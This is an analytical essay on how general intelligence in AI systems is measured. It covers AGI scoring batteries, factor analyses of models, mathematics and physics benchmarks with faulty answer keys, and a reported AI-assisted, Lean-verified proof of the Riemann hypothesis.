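Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which covers three abilities: linking new pieces of information, remembering the gist of stories and events, and remembering things word for word. Neither kept anything appreciable from earlier sessions. This lack of lasting learning also limits what a model can get from reading a textbook.

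In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) examined the other missing points. They thought ordinary engineering could probably recover nearly all of them, and that only memory storage needed a breakthrough. On a test of spatial reasoning, for example, GPT-4o had scored 43.8% and GPT-5 70.8%, compared with 88.9% for people. Adam Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, gave a 50% chance that some company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that newer models had increased his confidence in this forecast.

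These scores are now old, and in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra's published results with many proposed tests of general intelligence, and notes that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the dimensions. Astra's success on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that it would do better than GPT-5 at induction and adaptation. But only 3 of the 43 points GPT-5 lost were for reasoning, so a perfect reasoning score would have raised its total only from 57 to 60. It lost 10 points on memory storage, 7 on speed, and 6 each on working memory, memory retrieval and vision.

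### How the weights shape the total

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. The choice makes a large difference. Here are the same marks under three sets of weights:

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points for each domain | 27 | 57 |
| 20 each for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, with the other seven sharing 40 | 41 | 74 |
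| 30 for long-term memory storage, with the other nine sharing 70 | 21 | 44 |

Khoja and Hiscott's description of GPT-5 as "halfway to AGI" holds only under the weights in the first row. Someone who thinks lasting memory is essential could score it at 44, and someone who cares mostly about academic skills could score it at 74, even if they agree on what GPT-5 can do. The weights affect how far a system appears to be from AGI but not whether it qualifies, because a total of 100 requires full marks in every domain under all three schemes.

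Critics also object to adding up the domain scores, because a strength in one domain can then make up for the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They warn that a system could score 90 and still have a kind of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. A geometric mean would prevent this, but it would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero because they score zero on memory, even though GPT-5 is plainly an improvement. A list of the ten scores is probably better than either kind of average.

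The weights also limit mathematics to 10 points. The syllabus stops at calculus and GPT-5 already has full marks, so a system that proved the Riemann hypothesis would get no extra credit. By this definition, the ability to do research mathematics is not necessary for general intelligence and is far from sufficient.

### Objections to the definition

The standard of a well-educated adult is harder to meet than it sounds. The sample knowledge questions cover the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council, the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture and the definition of a positive externality. Few graduates could answer all four. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 represents someone "highly proficient" who has mastered all the tested dimensions, not simply someone with a degree. A real well-educated adult might therefore score well below 100,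 and a machine with the same score would fail a test meant to identify machines that match such an adult. Giving the battery to a few hundred graduates could settle this.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. A model may keep a long record in its context because it has no lasting memory, or search the web because it can't reliably recall facts. Hendrycks and colleagues don't credit a system with the missing ability when it uses such a workaround. Critics also object that writing out reasoning step by step is itself a workaround, since it uses skill with text to make up for weak logic, yet GPT-5 was allowed to do it. They add that a mind might be as general as ours even if it consisted of several parts, none of which could pass the tests alone.

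Hendrycks and colleagues object that the workarounds are inefficient, and that long contexts fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information. This is a good reason to doubt that a particular workaround will work, but not to exclude workarounds in advance. It is better to test the system as people would use it, with tests long enough that a poor workaround would fail.

### Google DeepMind's profiles

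*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) proposed a second battery. Nearly all of the researchers, including Shane Legg, worked at Google DeepMind. They argue that earlier efforts, including the Hendrycks definition, leave out parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and holding back a habitual response. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. They leave speed off the list and would measure it separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

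They set five conditions for the tasks:

- Each task should isolate a particular ability, so that a low score points to a particular weakness.
- The examiners should keep the items private.
- An independent party should audit both the tasks and the results.
- The difficulty should range from tasks that people find easy to tasks that test the limits of human ability.
- The formats should vary, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower everyone's score.

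The human baseline would be a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (equivalent to finishing high school in the United States). They would take the same tests as the AI, with the same instructions and access to tools. For each of the ten faculties, the examiners would report the percentage of people that the system outperforms, without combining the results into an overall score.

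The idea grew out of Levels of AGI, a framework that Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2023. It treats a system's performance and the range of tasks it can handle as separate dimensions, and grades performance by the percentage of people the system outperforms.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match the capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. Suppose a person's score on faculty $i$ is $z_0 + z_i$, where the shared part $z_0$ and the separate parts $z_i$ are drawn independently from the same distribution, symmetric around zero. Every pair of faculties then correlates at 0.5, at the top of the usual human range. The person is above the median on all ten only if every $z_i$ is greater than $-z_0$. Since $-z_0$ has the same distribution as each $z_i$,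 the chance that it is the lowest of the eleven numbers is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

Only about one person in eleven would beat the median on all ten faculties. By the same reasoning, a system exactly at the median on every faculty would outperform only about one person in eleven on all ten. Scoring above the median on every faculty is a sensible target for a machine, but it is much harder than matching a typical adult.

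Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate the whole system, including any built-in tools. They admit that, oddly, a model then seems to become more intelligent when someone improves the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They accept this because companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and because a score for the model alone wouldn't show how the product behaves.

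Researchers have found large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* adds executive functions to this list and announces a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of all five abilities. Entries closed in April, and Google promised to announce the results on June 1. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes how one entrant built a benchmark for executive functions.

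A contest like this can produce tests, but a profile also needs the large human sample. Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method with three hypothetical systems and no real ones. The framework is a good plan for gathering evidence, but we can't yet use it to judge how general any current model is.

### Whether a test measures the same ability in a machine

Psychologists chose the tests in these batteries because they work on people. A person who can repeat nine digits backwards has good working memory, but the same answer shows much less about a language model, which can usually look back at the digits in its context.

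The technical name for what may be missing is measurement invariance. In a standard model, the score on item $i$ depends on the underlying ability $\xi$ like this:

$$X_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i\, \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\tau_i$ reflects how easy the item is, $\lambda_i$ how strongly it depends on the ability, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Strong invariance requires $\tau_i$ and $\lambda_i$ to be the same in both groups. If an item is easier for models for some reason unrelated to the ability, a model and a person with equal scores do not have equal ability. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers cannot interpret a machine's score on a human test as they would a person's until they have checked for invariance.

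Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known test of reasoning with visual patterns, can measure different abilities in AI models than in people. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models in 2025 did worse than most people when shown the pictures. When given written descriptions of the same puzzles, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. People with normal eyesight can easily see what is in the pictures, so their scores mainly reflect reasoning, while those models' scores also reflected how well they processed images.

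Personality questionnaires often include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026) summarises work by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. Across the scales, people's average answers to statements worded in opposite directions had correlations between -0.69 and -0.82. For the models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81, so models that agreed with a statement also tended to agree with its opposite. Response bias, such as a habit of agreeing, accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's.

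A habit of agreeing can distort answers to a questionnaire, which has no right answers, but it can't produce a correct proof. The result is therefore strong evidence against giving models personality tests, though weaker evidence against tests of ability. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) adds that a poor fit may mean the test needs redesigning for machines, not that the trait is absent. Strict invariance is also demanding, and some questionnaires about values fail it when researchers compare people in different countries.

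*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) goes further and rejects Cattell-Horn-Carroll tests for models altogether. Part of its evidence is that eight models all scored 100% on 50 knowledge questions, a result that guessing would produce about once in $10^{120}$ attempts. This rules out guessing, which was not in dispute. The questions were probably too easy, and harder ones would fix that.

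How much invariance matters depends on what the examiner wants to conclude. If a model can't count the people in a picture, it can't do that task, whatever the reason, and the examiner needs no theory of intelligence to say so. Invariance matters more when the examiner infers abilities that the battery did not test, as people do with bar exam results. Intelligence tests have long predicted people's education and job performance, but batteries for machines have no such record yet. It is safest to read the score as evidence only of what the system can do on the tested tasks, and to be suspicious of claims about its other abilities.

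### Factor analyses of models

Researchers can check whether abilities also correlate in machines by treating many models as if they were people. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 language models from a public repository, removed near-copies, and analysed the remaining 591 on 12 tests. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, well above the human average. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores.

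A general factor can exist among weak models, just as it does among young children, so finding one did not mean that the models were highly intelligent. The median model solved fewer than 9% of the problems in one test of primary-school arithmetic. Ilić and Gignac avoided calling their factor "artificial general intelligence", partly because none of the tests measured spatial ability, and they left open whether it reflected intelligence or learned expertise.

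The human categories did not carry over well. The two researchers had expected separate factors for fluid reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, but a model with those factors produced impossible values. They found only one smaller factor, which combined reading with knowledge. Their tests may partly explain this. They had classed a test of everyday common sense as fluid reasoning, but it correlated at 0.95 with a test they had classed as reading.

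A set of questions on statistics, algebra and econometrics had the highest loading on the general factor, 0.96. Mathematics was therefore the best single predictor of a model's scores on the other tests, among the models tested. It would be a mistake to apply this to current systems, because the questions were at school and undergraduate level and the models ranged only from very poor to fairly good. The correlation also gives no reason to think that a model that improves at mathematics will gain lasting memory. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but zero for lasting memory.

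Newer studies also find a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on 10 widely used benchmarks. It reasonably concludes that many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing, and it adds tests of more basic abilities to supplement them.

Krakauer examined how the pattern changed over time, using four benchmarks. The largest component, which is similar to the general factor, explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024. It explained only 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began training models to reason at length. The later group contained just four models, and random scores for four models would usually give a largest component above 50%. The drop is therefore weak evidence that models have begun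 to specialise after a period of improving at everything together, and more data is needed to test this.

Model size may also explain the strength of the factor. Size could raise scores on many different tests, much as age gives primary school children both bigger feet and larger vocabularies. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. When Kearns built a statistical model that accounted for size separately, the dominant factor disappeared, and the statistical model predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than a rival method did. Krakauer mentions other possible causes, including that companies train on much the same text, aim for the same benchmarks, and release models that are better all round than earlier ones.

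Even a real general factor wouldn't show that any particular system is general, because how capable a system is and how evenly its capability is spread are different properties. Researchers have found specialists with high capability and generalists with low capability among people, other animals and AI systems. A system that scored 5.7 in each of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains would total 57, the same as GPT-5. It would remember some of last weekend's film, which GPT-5 could not, but it would fail many of the mathematics problems that GPT-5 solved.

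## Examinations in advanced mathematics and physics

Hendrycks and colleagues' battery stops at calculus, and GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025. Examiners who want harder questions often turn to university mathematics and physics. The learnability standard covers these subjects because people can learn them, though it takes years. Memorising a few tricks isn't enough, because later ideas depend on earlier ones. A student who never understood limits, for example, will struggle with calculus and everything that uses it. Answers are also often much easier to check than to find. Finding the factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but multiplying 89 by 97 to confirm the answer is quick.

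### A degree for a robot

In 2012 Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers behind the coffee test, proposed the robot college student test. MIRI quotes the standard, under which a robot passes if it can enrol at a human university, take classes "in the same way as humans" and get its degree.

A degree is a good test of learning because students start without knowing the subject. They have to follow lectures, understand why their homework was wrong and work with others in the laboratory. Most academic benchmarks include only the final exam. A model takes this exam after training on textbooks, lecture notes and many worked solutions, so a high score shows that it knows the subject but not how efficiently it learned it.

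Failing such an exam shows even less, because most people never master advanced mathematics and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition that Epoch, a research organisation that measures AI progress, held at MIT in 2025. About forty exceptional undergraduates and specialists worked in eight teams, with internet access, and had four and a half hours to answer 23 questions from FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark. The average team solved 19%, and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%. The teams had less than an hour of one person's work per question, and would probably have done better with more time. But Epoch had picked these people for their talent and chosen questions to suit them. Most people would score lower than 19%, so a score that low isn't evidence that someone lacks general intelligence.

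A different objection to relying on a pass is that formal subjects may be unusually easy for machines. Developers can train a model on millions of mathematics problems that a program marks, but no program can reliably mark a eulogy or a negotiation. The mathematician Yang-Hui He (2026) adds in *Calabi-Yau at 50* that companies chose mathematics because they want to sell verifiability. Because a subject that is easy to examine is also easy to train on, a model's skill in it may far exceed its other abilities.

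There is some evidence that an AI system can excel at mathematics without doing as well on other tasks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on software engineering. That gap is small, and software, like mathematics, is fairly easy to check. GPT-5 is a much clearer example, with full marks for mathematics and zero for lasting memory.

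### FrontierMath

More than 70 mathematicians wrote the problems for FrontierMath, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), and Epoch AI kept nearly all of them private to prevent contamination. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. In May 2025 Epoch flew thirty people, including Yang-Hui He, to Berkeley to write problems that a professional mathematician might work on or hand to a collaborator. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days.

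A model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that outputs its answer. A computer compares the output with the stored answer and awards one point or none. Tier 4 answers are typically exact numbers of twenty digits or more, so a blind guess has almost no chance of being right.

He reprints a public sample by the number theorist Ken Ono. It has three stages:

1. Find the smallest prime number that meets four conditions, the last of which concerns an elliptic curve (a kind of cubic equation). The prime 47 meets the first three but fails the last. The right prime is 227, and the conditions also fix a second prime, 5.
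2. Take two infinite expressions, $F$ and $G$, and find the value $\alpha$ that $F - G + F/G - G/F$ approaches as their input closes in on 227/20. Both $F$ and $G$ grow without limit there, but their difference does not.
3. Find the simplest polynomial that has $\alpha$ as a root, work out its values at 227 and 5, add them, raise the sum to the fourth power, and divide by the size of a related number system.

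The result is a whole number of about seventy digits. The first and last stages are routine for someone who knows the area and has a computer. The middle stage is very hard unless the solver recognises $F$ as one of the mock theta functions that Srinivasa Ramanujan described in 1920. Ono helped to prove a formula for exactly this difference, which here reduces to a sum of ten terms. Much of the difficulty is in knowing which theorem to use, so a model trained on a large part of published mathematics has a big advantage.

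In July 2025, o4-mini had the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, at 6.3%, and most leading models scored zero (Wolf, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, 2025). GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier, solving 40 of the 41 private problems. The Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that Astra had solved the only Tier 4 problem still unsolved by any AI, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

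The early and late scores are not directly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) says that in June Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed another 7, so even a perfect system might have scored well below 100% on the old version. Still, models went from solving three problems to forty, and corrections to 12 problems can't account for most of that increase.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and its access to the problems is another possible concern. It could see 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, with their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. If this access had helped, OpenAI's models should have done better on the 28, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the withheld problems. Astra missed only one problem in the revised tier, so it must have solved nearly all the withheld problems too, unless Epoch had removed most of them.

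### Calculations in theoretical physics

Physics looked harder for AI at first. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* tested leading models on 57 new problems and found the research-level ones "mostly unsolved". *Physics* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on university-level problems, and the best, o3-mini, scored 59.9%. An updated table in the paper lists Astra at 90.4%.

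*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., October 2026) contains 50 problems from specialists who were asked for the hardest they could devise with a definite but unpublished answer. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, while physicists in neighbouring specialties would need considerably longer.

Many of the contributors adapted a problem from one of their own recent papers. One such paper showed how information escapes from a kind of black hole in five-dimensional spacetime. The new problem is to find when a certain turning point comes in four dimensions, and the problem statement doesn't include a reference to the paper. A solver has to find the method, adapt the equations, and solve them numerically without the calculation breaking down at the end points. Solving the problem took one of the paper's authors about a day.

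With web search and code execution, Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of $2.33. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the weakest of the five systems solved 21. Each system had only one run, so small differences mean little. No system solved the problem that Astra missed, which was to find an equation that produces a given curve. Chandra and colleagues admit that the problem's solution involves some play on the terms of the question.

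They also doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50. In calculation, Astra has therefore reached the level of humanity's specialists rather than of one educated adult. But the problems are what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" research, which applies known techniques to new cases. Many of them rely on formulas from particular papers, and Astra still got 46 right without web search, so it has evidently memorised much of the literature. That won't matter to a physicist who wants a calculation done, but it should matter to someone testing the learnability standard, because memorised formulas count as priors.

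### Faulty answer keys

Chandra and colleagues at first marked Astra wrong on several other problems. When the experts rechecked these problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was right in every case.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Yale University, measured how common such mistakes are. The team examined six widely used physics benchmarks. For four of them, it asked physicists what had gone wrong on the 250 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt.

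| Cause of the failure | Questions |
|---|---|
| The question or its reference answer was faulty | 143 |
| The automatic grader rejected a correct answer | 95 |
| The model made a real error | 12 |

Some of the grading errors were elementary. One question asked for the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight $P$ with a fourth on top. The model answered $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, the answer key had $\sqrt{6}P/18$, and the grader gave no credit, although the two are equal. Faulty questions often failed to state a convention. A question from CritPt, another of the six benchmarks, asked for an energy without specifying which of two standard definitions of spin it used, and the choice changes the answer by a factor of four.

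The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) led with the 12 real errors out of 250. That figure makes the model look more reliable than it was. Faulty questions often had no right answer, and the sample left out every question that the model answered correctly on only some attempts. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test written by experts, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 78.7% after the faulty ones were removed, although at least one of its four attempts was correct on 91% of the questions.

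Some of the remaining errors were careless. One question required the model to derive three numbers and add them. On all four attempts, it correctly found 48, 16 and 128 but then added their reciprocals instead.

Wrong keys do far more damage when the system is good. Suppose a share $e$ of the keys is wrong, the model truly answers a share $p$ of the questions correctly, and a wrong key never matches its answer. Then the model scores $p(1-e)$. Of the answers marked wrong, the share that is actually right is:

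$$\frac{pe}{1 - p(1-e)}$$

With 10% of the keys wrong, two models would fare like this:

| True accuracy | Score | "Wrong" answers that are actually right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 9% |
| 98% | 88% | 83% |

Examiners could therefore overlook the faults for years while models were weak. Careful review doesn't seem to be enough to prevent them. According to Epoch AI, experts spent an average of more than 40 hours reviewing each CritPt challenge, yet Ansari and colleagues found faults in 21 of the 56 they checked. Epoch had to fix or remove 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that one public sample problem contained a mistake, and that several models had correctly answered the question as printed.

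Rechecking only the answers marked wrong tends to raise a model's score, because it misses errors in the key that the model's answers happen to match. Such a match is unlikely with long numerical answers, unless the model's answer and the key come from the same source. This is possible in TheoPhysEval, since some contributors used AI to help solve their own problems. Epoch used AI to flag errors in FrontierMath and then had people review them. This is sensible as long as the reviewers work through the mathematics themselves. If they deferred to the models, the corrected key would simply reproduce the models' answers, right or wrong.

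We should be equally cautious about low scores. Astra's 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools, doesn't show that its knowledge is narrow, because the Yale-led team threw out 86 of the 202 physics questions they took from that exam. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, so Astra could have done better, but we can't tell how much better without a corrected answer key for the other subjects.

### Answers and proofs

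A correct final answer doesn't show how the solver found it, even if the answer key is perfect. Someone asked for the sum of the first thousand odd numbers might try 1, then 1 + 3, then 1 + 3 + 5, notice the squares 1, 4 and 9, and answer 1,000,000 without knowing why the sums are squares. Extrapolating from a few cases in this way fails on a similar-looking problem. If we join every pair of points on a circle with a straight line, one to five points divide the disc into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which suggests 32 for six points, but the maximum is 31.

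*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) doubts that hard answer-only tests such as FrontierMath measure reasoning. A seventy-digit answer rules out blind guessing, but a solver might still find it by extending a pattern from small cases. Mathematicians also work from hunches, but their colleagues expect a proof afterwards.

The best-known examination in proof writing is the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 in 2024, a silver-medal score, and 35 in 2025, a gold-medal score. Olympiad problems need ingenuity but little advanced knowledge, so these results did not show whether models could write proofs in research mathematics.

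AI systems can now write proofs, though less reliably than they produce answers. First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems in October, each with a known solution of at most 12 pages. The systems had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts then met for two days to mark the proofs without knowing which system had written them. A wrong proof could earn a negative score, which was worse than leaving the problem blank.

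Astra alone solved seven of the ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness built around Astra, solved nine for $1,888. Each had solved two fewer in the previous round. A system built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, cost about $2,000 and made major errors in every proof.

The reviewers also found weaknesses that they could not have seen in a numerical answer. Only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, and a third of ProofCouncil's had negative average scores for writing quality. These faults matter in a mathematician, because readers need to follow an argument and know which parts are new. They are weaker evidence about general intelligence, since many intelligent people write badly.

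Ten problems are too few to measure a success rate precisely, but marking even ten took thirty people two days. A computer can mark hundreds of FrontierMath answers without experts. It can also check proofs written in a language such as Lean, so a test can require proofs for many problems without needing experts to mark them. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, required such proofs for 68 problems that nobody had solved, and Astra scored 3% on a budget of $300 per problem. Yang-Hui He concludes from FrontierMath that AI can solve a generic, well-defined research problem in mathematics 90% of the time. The Erdős result suggests that this is true only of problems somebody has already solved.

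### What an examination leaves out

Much of the work in physics comes before there is a calculation with a checkable answer. Someone has to build a theory, ask an interesting question about it, and turn the question into something one can calculate. Examination candidates receive a problem for which this work has already been done.

Chandra and colleagues think current systems are much weaker at these earlier stages. When a problem proves too hard, a good researcher looks for an easier one that is still interesting. In the team's experience, AI systems rarely do this. When asked to suggest new problems, the systems dwell on details that physicists find dull. Chandra and colleagues stress that these are impressions they could not quantify. Ansari and colleagues have slightly firmer evidence. They had GPT-based agents work on several open problems in theoretical physics, using methods that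 had succeeded in mathematics, and the agents did not fully solve any. John Sous, one of the team, told The News International that AI will do extremely well on any well-defined problem, but that building a model of something confusing is a "very artistic" process.

Very few physics graduates ever build a theory, so this gap matters much less if AI systems are compared with one educated adult than if they are compared with humanity's specialists.

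Yang-Hui He and colleagues have proposed a test for one of the missing skills. Their Birch Test, named after the number theorist Bryan Birch, requires an AI to produce a conjecture without human guidance. The conjecture must be possible to state precisely and hard enough that mathematicians choose to work on it. According to Yang-Hui He, no major conjecture has passed. The closest is a pattern in the statistics of elliptic curves, called murmurations because its graph looks like a flock of starlings. Number theorists are still working on it, but it fails the test because He and his collaborators guided the search.

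Examinations also don't test whether a system can learn a field from scratch, which was the point of the proposal to send a robot to university. An examiner could test this by teaching topology to a model trained without it and counting the exercises the model needs before it can pass the exam.

The final mark on a TheoPhysEval problem doesn't show whether the solver learned anything from working on it. Supervisors used to give problems like these to new graduate students because working through one teaches the literature and the techniques. A student who spends several weeks on the black hole problem will find the next one easier. Astra solves it for a couple of dollars, but unless its harness saves notes, it carries nothing it learned into the next problem.

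## Unsolved research problems in mathematics

Open problems avoid the main weakness of examinations, because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has found. However, companies announce successes far more often than failures, so their announcements are poor evidence of a model's success rate. If one model solved 10 of 20 problems and another solved 10 of 1,000, the announcements would look alike, although the success rates would be 50% and 1%.

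Like a medical case report of one patient's recovery, each result shows that success is possible, but not how often it happens. The useful details are who chose the problem, who chose the approach, how much computing the model used, and whether the solution needed new ideas.

### What the Riemann hypothesis says

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the prime numbers through the zeta function:

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \cdots = \prod_{p} \frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}$$

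The product on the right has one factor for each prime $p$, which is how the function encodes the primes. Both expressions converge when the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, and the function has a standard extension to other complex numbers. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis is that all these other zeros lie on the line where the real part of $s$ is 1/2 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

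If so, the usual estimate of how many primes there are up to $x$, written $\mathrm{li}(x)$, is never far wrong. For any $x$ above 2,657, the error is less than

$$\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

There are 78,498 primes below a million. The logarithmic integral gives an estimate of about 78,628, which is 130 too many. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error here can be at most about 550. If the zeta function had even one nontrivial zero off the critical line, the estimate of the number of primes below $x$ would be off by far more than the hypothesis allows for some values of $x$.

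### An attempt that failed

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had improved a related result. Mathematicians had already proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

Even 100% would not have proved the hypothesis. In the same sense of "percent", 100% of whole numbers are non-squares, yet there are infinitely many squares. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that none of Claude's approaches could lead to a proof of the hypothesis itself. According to the magazine, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other copies of itself vet its approaches. It also reported that the people running Claude did little except encourage it, for example by telling it to "keep going".

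This case report is unusually informative because it includes the failure. It also shows roughly how far a Claude model got on the same problem with almost no mathematical guidance, which helps in judging what happened next.

### Alpöge's part and Claude's part

Three months later, Alpöge and Claude succeeded. Alpöge chose the problem, which he had hoped to work on since he was a student. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints much of the letter in which he announced the proof and described how they found it. His timeline starts on 6 October, with a result OpenAI had announced, and ends on 16 November.

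The proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's method for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, which concerns the number of points on certain curves. In outline, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times at every point, as $(x-3)^5$ is zero five times at 3. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times at each point, there are at most ten points.

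One can check whether a polynomial's zero is repeated by differentiating the polynomial and seeing whether the derivatives are zero there too. There is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, so the method doesn't carry over directly to the primes. Alpöge had two ideas, one of them "new and shocking", that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards a similar situation for the primes. He and Claude looked at imitating repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, so a sum over the numbers up to a million would need a thousand lifts in a row. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

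Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and he admits he has little mastery of some of the theory in that part of the proof. So he chose the problem and most of the direction, while Claude supplied technical steps that he could not easily have worked out himself. Alpöge's role supports Marcus's point that the work needed a mathematician. The failed attempt in August also supports it, but that attempt is a poor control because OpenAI's October result did not yet exist and the model may have been weaker.

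### How mathematicians checked the proof

Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Williams thinks this is probably more than people have ever written in that language. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four within a day:

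1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by it? Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. Does it prove that statement and not a lookalike? A dishonest file could define "Riemann hypothesis" to mean 1 = 1 and then prove it. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
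4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean? Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of these come with a proof that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming ordinary set theory.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that one independent checker finished checking the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland used Claude Code to run the checks, but the checkers are ordinary programs whose results don't depend on a language model, so this is not a serious conflict of interest.

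Ordinary proofs are much harder to check. On the day of the announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

Lean certifies only the formal proof, so any written explanation must be checked separately. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. They found that the solution's Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. An examiner who wants to know how a model reasoned therefore can't rely on its written explanation just because Lean has certified the theorem.

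### From a certificate to an explanation

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it takes about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a readable one. Six checkers accepted the compact edition. Because that edition is less than a two-hundredth as long as the original proof, the original's 17 million lines are weak evidence of how hard the theorem was.

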